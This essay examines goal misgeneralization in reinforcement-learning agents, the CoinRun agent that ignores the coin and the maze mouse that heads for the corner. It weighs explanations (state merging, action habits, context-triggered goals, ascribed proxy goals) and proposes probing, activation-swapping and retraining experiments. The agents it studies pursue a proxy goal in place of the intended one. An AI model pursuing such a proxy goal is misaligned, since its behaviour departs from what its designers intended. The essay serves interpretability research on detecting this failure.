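Moving the goal during training mostly cures the failure, but almost any explanation of the failure would predict that. To find out whether the agents really merge the goal with its usual place, we need to set out the argument for a merge and test each step. Langosco and colleagues don't make this argument. It is what state-abstraction theory suggests when we apply it to their agents:

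1. On every state the agent can meet in training, the intended reward and the proxy reward agree.
2. A network keeps only the distinctions between states that training rewarded.
3. The network therefore puts reaching the goal and reaching its usual place in the same group.
4. That shared group causes the agent's behaviour at test.

### Do the two rewards agree in training?

In CoinRun and the fixed-corner maze, the rewards agree because the researchers built the levels that way. In the n = 5 maze they don't, since a mouse standing in the corner earned nothing if the cheese was two squares away. This is a problem for the argument because the best evidence of a merge, the "up" signal in channel 121, comes from the n = 5 network. Even if we weaken the premise to say that the rewards nearly agree, training still rewarded telling the cheese from the corner, and the cheese channels show that the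 network learned to do so.

Agreement between rewards also doesn't show which goal the network learned, because many rewards agree in training. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post based on a summer-school discussion, lists goals that would all have worked in CoinRun training: picking up the coin and going to the end of the level, just going to the end, and always travelling right.

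### Do networks keep only what training rewarded?

This is the weakest premise. The best evidence against it comes from image classifiers that learned to rely on a shortcut.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In one version of the data, every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land. When the backgrounds no longer matched the birds, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background fell to 38.4%. The same network scored 94% when they replaced the background with plain grey, almost as high as a network trained only on grey backgrounds, so it could recognize the birds but often classified them by background when the two conflicted.

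That network had the advantage of earlier training on a large collection of ordinary photographs, so Kirichenko and colleagues ran a second experiment with networks trained from scratch. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and something harder to recognize in its bottom half, and in training the two halves always matched. The networks relied entirely on the digit and scored 0% on the worst combination when the halves disagreed.

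Kirichenko and colleagues then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on the output of its last convolutional layer, using images in which the top half no longer predicted the bottom half. The classifier identified the bottom half with high accuracy when the choice was between a 7 and a 9, or between a coat and a dress. When the choice was between a car and a truck, it did so only if a few of the original training images had mismatched halves. A perfect shortcut can therefore keep a network from learning a feature, but mainly when the feature is much harder to learn than the shortcut.

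A coin is a simple object, closer to a digit than to a truck, so these results suggest that the CoinRun network could retain information about it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the classifier read a convolutional layer, while Trinh and colleagues' help-seeking controller, which made no apparent use of the coin, read the agent's second-to-last layer. The bottom half of each image also varied with the correct answer, so representing it could help the network predict that answer. The coin is informative too, since it comes into view only when the reward is near. But the cheese in the fixed-corner maze was in the same corner in every state, so representing it would not have helped predict anything.

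Researchers who study classifiers call an extreme form of merging "neural collapse". The activations in the network's late layers shrink towards a single point for all training images of one class. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, looked for this in four standard datasets and found that it didn't seem to occur within the usual amount of training. They also cite earlier work in which collapse affected only the training images, so a network could merge its training states and still separate new ones.

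Networks do lose some distinctions, however. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) studied a network that classified skin lesions as harmless or cancerous. Nearly half the harmless cases had a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the cancerous ones did. Some neurons in the layer before the output responded to the lesion and others to the patch. A few responded to the lesion in images without a patch but to the patch in images with one. Retraining the last layer can't separate the two signals in these mixed neurons, because it can only change the weight given to each neuron's whole output. Le and colleagues identified the mixed neurons from activation maps, which they warn may be inaccurate.

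A network's design can also remove a distinction, regardless of what training rewards. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) traces much of the mixing in image classifiers to a layer that averages each channel over the whole image. If a coin detector outputs 1 at the coin and 0 everywhere else, the average is the same wherever the coin is. The CoinRun network that Hilton's team studied doesn't have this problem, because its fully connected layers have separate weights for each position.

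The best support for the premise comes from a simplified version of the cheese task. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained a mouse on an open 11 by 11 grid. In their main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and on a random square in the rest. Training typically went through three stages:

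| Stage | What the mouse does | Average complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Takes a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if it lies on such a path | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

The complexity figure estimates the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely training has to set the network's weights to get a given level of performance. When the coefficient is low, many nearby settings work about equally well. In every run, the estimate gradually fell during the third stage, although the policy hardly changed. Training was simplifying the network without any gain in reward, which roughly matches the premise.

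Their theory also explains why a simple policy can beat a better one. It describes an idealized learner that has seen n episodes and prefers the policy with the lower value of:

n × regret + complexity × log n

Suppose the better policy has 200 more units of complexity than the simpler one and 0.01 less regret per episode. The learner then prefers the simpler policy until it has seen about 250,000 episodes. If the two policies earn the same reward in training, as they do when the goal is always in the same corner, the regret terms cancel and the learner prefers the simpler policy however long it trains.

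Elliott and colleagues leave open how closely real training follows this ideal. Their measure also concerns the network's weights and doesn't show whether the cheese can still be read from the activations. The evidence supports the weaker premise that networks tend not to use distinctions that training didn't reward, though they often keep them.

### Would the goal and its usual place share a group?

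Even if the network kept only the distinctions that training rewarded, it wouldn't necessarily group the goal with its usual place. In training, the agent always reached the coin and the end of the level together, so there were no separate kinds of success to merge. When the coin and the end are separated, how the network groups the new cases depends on which features it uses. It could count reaching the end as success, or reaching either one, or only reaching both, and all three groupings fit the training states.

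The choice of grouping matters because the merge is usually described as counting reaching the coin and reaching the end as the same achievement. That describes only the either-or grouping, which fits the CoinRun agent poorly. The place-only grouping puts touching a coin in the middle of the level with being there without one, and the end of the level with a coin with the end without one. If the CoinRun agent merges anything, it probably merges those two end states.

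The second stage of Elliott and colleagues' experiment shows that still other groupings are possible. The mouse never moves right or down, so it never turns back for cheese. But it goes up when it is directly below the cheese, and left when it is directly to the right of it. So it responds to the cheese's position in some states and ignores it in others, but always heads for the corner. This policy would earn full reward if the cheese were always in the corner.

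A defender could reply that networks favour simple solutions and that the place-only grouping is the simplest. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggests, as an untested guess, that a simple goal constrains fewer of the network's parameters, so more settings of the network produce it and training is more likely to find one. If this is right, the preference for simplicity explains the grouping, and the agreement between the rewards only makes it possible. But "always travel right" is even simpler, so the same argument may favour a habit over any grouping that recognizes the end of the level.

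### Does the shared group cause the behaviour?

A network could merge two states somewhere without affecting what the agent does. For example, the CoinRun critic's value estimate at the end of the level doesn't depend on the coin. This could have shaped the actor during training, but it can't directly cause the agent to run past a coin at test time, since only the actor chooses actions.

Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, tested how much an agent's behaviour depends on its representation of the goal. Their agents learned to navigate mazes from recorded data and received the goal as a separate input. The best version of this input was a list of the exact path distances between the goal and a set of landmarks. Sakib and colleagues then distorted the list and retrained the agents.

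At the strongest setting, the distorted lists put distant goals in roughly the reverse of their true order. Success fell by only 5 to 6 percentage points, which was within the range of chance. By contrast, adding features describing the agent's own position raised one algorithm's success in a large maze from 32% to 84%.

An agent can therefore navigate well with a badly distorted representation of the goal, so when it fails, a flaw in that representation needn't be the cause. But the experiment didn't merge any goals. Sakib and colleagues drew the noise once and kept it fixed. This changed which goals looked similar but left each goal with its own recognizable code. The task also differs from CoinRun, where the network has to find the coin in a picture.

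The maze network provides more direct evidence, because zeroing channel 121 changed where the mouse went. This supports the causal premise for the n = 5 network, although the channel may only add up separate pulls towards the cheese and the corner.

### The triviality objection

The merge explanation also faces a more general objection, which is that it may be true of every agent that makes a mistake. Take any policy π and group states by the action probabilities it produces:

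φ(s) = π(s)

This is a valid state abstraction, and an agent can follow the policy knowing only which group each state belongs to. An abstraction like this exists for a skilled agent, a broken one, and one that picks actions from a table of random numbers.

The CoinRun actor chooses among nine actions, so grouping states by its most likely action sorts all the states in the game into at most nine groups. Whenever the agent does something wrong in a new state, there will almost certainly be a training state in which it did the same thing and was right, so we can say it merged the two states. If the agent had stopped and jumped on the spot when it saw the moved coin, we could have said it merged the coin with an obstacle.

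The merging explanation fits every possible outcome, so it doesn't explain the one that happened. It is also circular, because we infer the merge from the agent running past the coin and then use it to explain that same behavior. Looking inside the network doesn't necessarily help, because someone who wants to find a merge can choose a tolerance loose enough to count different activations as the same.

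The objection defeats any claim about merging that rests on behaviour alone. A claim about merging has content only if it names a layer and predicts the result of an intervention that could turn out otherwise. For CoinRun, the claim might be that by the second-to-last layer, the network has lost the position of a coin that isn't next to a wall. No classifier would then be able to read the position from that layer, and retraining the output layer couldn't make the agent fetch the coin.

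Two measurements at the same layer distinguish the possibilities. The first is how accurately a classifier trained on the activations predicts the object's position. The second is whether the output changes when the part of the activations that should encode the object's position is replaced with the values from an image where the object is elsewhere.

| Can a classifier read the position? | Does swapping change the output? | Interpretation |
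|---|---|---|
| No | No | The states are probably merged by this layer |
| Yes | No | The layer keeps the difference and later layers ignore it |
| Yes | Yes | The network keeps the difference and uses it |
| No | Yes | The classifier is too weak, or the swap changed something else |

An agent that runs past the coin could fit either of the first two rows, but only the first row supports the claim that the network can't tell the states apart. In the second, the actor merges the states only in the trivial sense that it acts the same way in both.

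### A habit of action

A rival explanation for CoinRun is that the agent has no destination and has learned to move right and deal with whatever is in the way. This fits well with how the agent passes through the permeable end wall and how it jumps endlessly at an ordinary end wall with the coin behind it.

Elliott and colleagues' mouse shows how readily such a habit can arise. Early in training, it learned to move up or left at random, and when it learned this didn't depend on how often the cheese was in the corner or how heavily the reward was discounted. In an open grid, the habit always leads to the top-left corner eventually, because the walls stop the mouse from overshooting. Its only drawback is that it is slow, since half the moves do nothing once the mouse is against the top or left wall.

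But a habit of moving in certain directions can't explain the maze agents. To reach the top right of a maze, the mouse often has to go down or left, and it has to choose the correct branch at each fork. An agent that only favoured two directions would get stuck at the first dead end.

The habit and the merge predict different behavior when the end of the level isn't on the right. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* points out that "always travel right" and "go to the end" would differ there. An agent with the habit would keep pressing right, while one that recognized the end as an achievement would turn round. Testing this would need some care, because a mirrored level looks unfamiliar and the agent might fail for that reason alone. But the habit doesn't predict whether the network represents the coin, since the layers could track the coin perfectly even if the actor didn't use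 that information.

### Several goals triggered by context

Mini and colleagues describe the n = 5 maze agent as pursuing different goals in different situations. On this account, the network represents the locations of both the cheese and the corner, and features of the maze determine which one more strongly influences where the mouse goes.

This explanation also has a triviality problem, because whatever an agent does, we can invent a goal that fits and a trigger that activates it. Mini and colleagues limit the problem by testing their model on runs they hadn't used to fit it. The distance from the cheese to the top-right 5 by 5 region alone predicted 77.5% of runs correctly. Their three-distance model reached 82.4%, and adding three more distances raised this only to 84.1%. A few triggers are therefore enough to predict most runs, although about a sixth remain unexplained.

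If the context account is right, the shared layers still encode the cheese's position when the mouse goes to the corner, and changing the right features of the maze should switch the mouse from one goal to the other. Mini and colleagues produced such a switch in one maze by lengthening the path to the cheese. The account is much less useful for the n = 1 agent, which never goes out of its way for the cheese, and for the CoinRun agent, which rarely if ever does so for the coin.

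### A proxy goal ascribed from behaviour

We could also decline to look inside the network and say only that the agent acts as if it wanted to reach the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues make this precise with a definition based on "agents" and "devices". An agent in this sense pursues a reward, while a device follows a fixed rule that turns observations into actions. For an observed path τ, the definition compares two probabilities:

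p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible rewards R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible devices d

Here η is the weight given to each reward or device before seeing the path. A policy counts as misgeneralizing its goal if it earns little of the intended reward at test and p_agent is on average larger than p_device for the paths it takes. We can then rank the rewards it might be pursuing:

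η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) η(R)

In the 20 by 20 grid, each possible reward was for reaching one particular square, and all squares had equal weight. The imagined agent headed for its square but sometimes made a random move, and the calculation averaged over every possible rate of random moves. A device detected only whether the next square in the direction it had last moved was empty, a wall, the start or the goal. Every table assigning actions to these observations had equal weight.

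On these assumptions, the test strongly favoured the agent hypothesis for the policy that kept going to the goal's old location, and favoured the device hypothesis for the policy that had memorized a single route.

This calculation doesn't use activations. A mouse that can't represent the cheese and a mouse that sees the cheese but prefers the corner would take the same paths and get the same score. The definition is therefore more a description of what the merge is supposed to explain than a competing explanation. It helps predict where the agent will go in a new level, but not whether retraining one layer would fix its behavior.

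The verdict also depends on which devices we allow. Suppose an agent walks right across a long, empty row until it reaches the edge of the grid. A device needs only one table entry to do this, "if the square ahead is empty, go right", and a quarter of all tables contain that entry. Under the agent hypothesis, we have to pick out a suitable destination from several hundred squares. The test therefore favours the device and would class "move right" as a rule without a goal.

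A device would need many more entries to get past CoinRun's saws and chasms, which would favour the agent hypothesis. But nobody can do the full calculation for a game that large. Whether the CoinRun actor has a proxy goal or a well-practised habit therefore depends partly on how we set up the comparison.

The table compares the four explanations. The merge column assumes a place-only grouping that is already present in the shared layers.

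| Test | Merge in the shared layers | Habit of action | Goals triggered by context | Proxy goal from behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the moved object's position from the last shared layer | Fails | No prediction | Works | No prediction |
| Retrain only the output layer on moved objects | Fails | Works if the position is readable | Should work | No prediction |
| Put the end of the level on the left | Turns round if it recognizes the end | Keeps pressing right | Depends on the triggers | Turns round |
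| Change the level's layout but not the object's position | Still goes to the usual place | Still goes the usual way | May switch goals | Still goes to the usual place |

### Swapping activations between goal and proxy states

The most direct test of a merge would compare a state where the agent is about to reach the goal with a matched state where it is about to reach only the usual place. In CoinRun, these could be two images of the end of a level that are identical except for the coin. An experimenter would run the network on both images and replace some activations from one with those from the other.

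The replacement has to be partial. If we replace every activation in a layer that all later computation depends on, the network will produce exactly its output for the other image, and we will learn nothing that we couldn't learn by showing it that image. We could find out how far the coin's influence extends by replacing only the activations around the coin, one layer at a time.

If the swap changed neither the value estimate nor the action probabilities at any layer, the network would be treating the end of the level the same with or without the coin. If the swap had an effect in early layers that faded in later ones, the layers where it faded would be the best candidates for where the merge happens. If it changed the value estimate but not the action probabilities, only the critic would be distinguishing the two cases.

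The actor is hard to test at the end wall because it moves right anyway. The experimenter would need to record small changes in its action probabilities and include states where the coin is behind or above the agent.

In the closest published experiment, Mini and colleagues swapped the cheese channels, and their results rule out a complete merge of cheese positions in the n = 5 network. But the researchers didn't match states where a move leads to the cheese with states where the same move leads to the corner, which is the comparison needed for channel 121.

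### Retraining only the output

Freezing the shared layers and retraining the actor's output on levels where the coin has been moved would test whether those layers still encode the information needed to reach it. Similar retraining often works in image classifiers. When Le and colleagues retrained the last layer of a bird classifier on balanced data, its accuracy on waterbirds shown against land backgrounds rose from 73% to 93%.

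Trinh and colleagues' help-seeking controller seems to be the closest anyone has come to this in CoinRun, but it could do well without locating the coin. A retrained actor would have less opportunity to do that, because it would have to steer towards the coin itself.

The experiment needs two controls. The first is to retrain the last layer on ordinary CoinRun levels, which should change nothing. Hill and colleagues found that retraining the last layer improves classifiers mainly because the retraining data are better balanced, and that it doesn't help when the balance is the same as in training. If retraining on ordinary levels did help, the improvement from moved coins would be harder to interpret. The second control is to retrain the last layer of a network whose other layers have random weights. Even random layers pass on some information about the image, so success with the trained layers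 means little unless they do better than the random ones.

If retraining the output didn't make the agent fetch coins, the experimenter could unfreeze one more layer at a time. The depth at which the agent began to fetch coins would indicate where the network had lost information about the coin or encoded it in an unusable form.

A mixed result is also possible. On lesions without a patch, retraining Le and colleagues' skin classifier raised its accuracy for cancerous lesions from 64% to 86% but lowered it for harmless ones from 94% to 78%. If the retrained CoinRun agent fetched more coins but fell into more chasms, its layers might have tied the coin to other features that the agent needs.

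### Looking for the cheese in the fixed-corner network

The n = 1 maze network is the best place to test whether training discards a distinction it never rewarded. Mini and colleagues left it out of their statistical comparison, and nobody seems to have published a layer-by-layer search for a representation of the cheese in it.

Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, provide a template. They trained a maze network with the cheese in random positions, then made 2,000 mazes with cheese on one particular square and 2,000 with no cheese. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of mazes with cheese that it identified and the share of its cheese reports that were correct.

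| Where the classifier read the network | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Outputs of the main convolutional blocks | 99.9–100% |
| Fully connected layer | 68.4% |
| Action scores | 81.2% |
| Value estimate | 2.7% |

The classifier scored 68.4% on the fully connected layer, barely above the 66.7% it would get by always predicting "cheese" with equal numbers of mazes in each set. But the network computes its action scores from that layer, and the cheese was easier to read from those scores, so the layer must have contained information that the classifier failed to find. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a layer has merged two states. The value estimate is a single number that also depends on the rest of the maze, so it could hardly identify cheese on one square.

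For the n = 1 network, the experimenter should vary the cheese's position instead of removing the cheese, and compare each layer with the same layer in an untrained network. If the position were harder to read from the trained layer, this would be strong evidence that training had discarded it. If it were equally easy to read from both, this would suggest that training had left the distinction alone. If the position could be read from every layer up to the actor's last, the agent's indifference to the cheese would come from the actor's weights. The shared layers would then not be merging the states, even though this is the network that explanation fits best.

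### Following the coin through training

We can't tell from a finished network whether it learned to detect the coin and later lost that ability, or never learned to detect it. Finding out would require saving copies of a CoinRun network throughout training and measuring, for each copy, how well its layers distinguish coins in different places and how strongly the actor and critic respond to them.

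Elliott and colleagues come closest to this. Their records show when the mouse switched from following a habit to heading for the corner, and later to heading for the cheese. In the run they present in most detail, stopping after 2,000 training steps would have produced a mouse that headed for the corner. But they tracked the policy and the network's overall complexity, not an internal signal for the cheese. They suggest measuring the complexity of individual layers, which could reveal changes inside the network that don't show in the policy.

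If a coin signal appeared early in training and faded once the agent became reliable, that would support the idea that training removes distinctions it doesn't reward. If the signal never appeared, the network would never have separated the states, and "merging" would be a misleading word. If the signal persisted while the actor's response to it stayed near zero, that would favour the habit explanation.

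The same copies could also reveal whether the end wall took the credit for the reward before the network had a usable coin signal.
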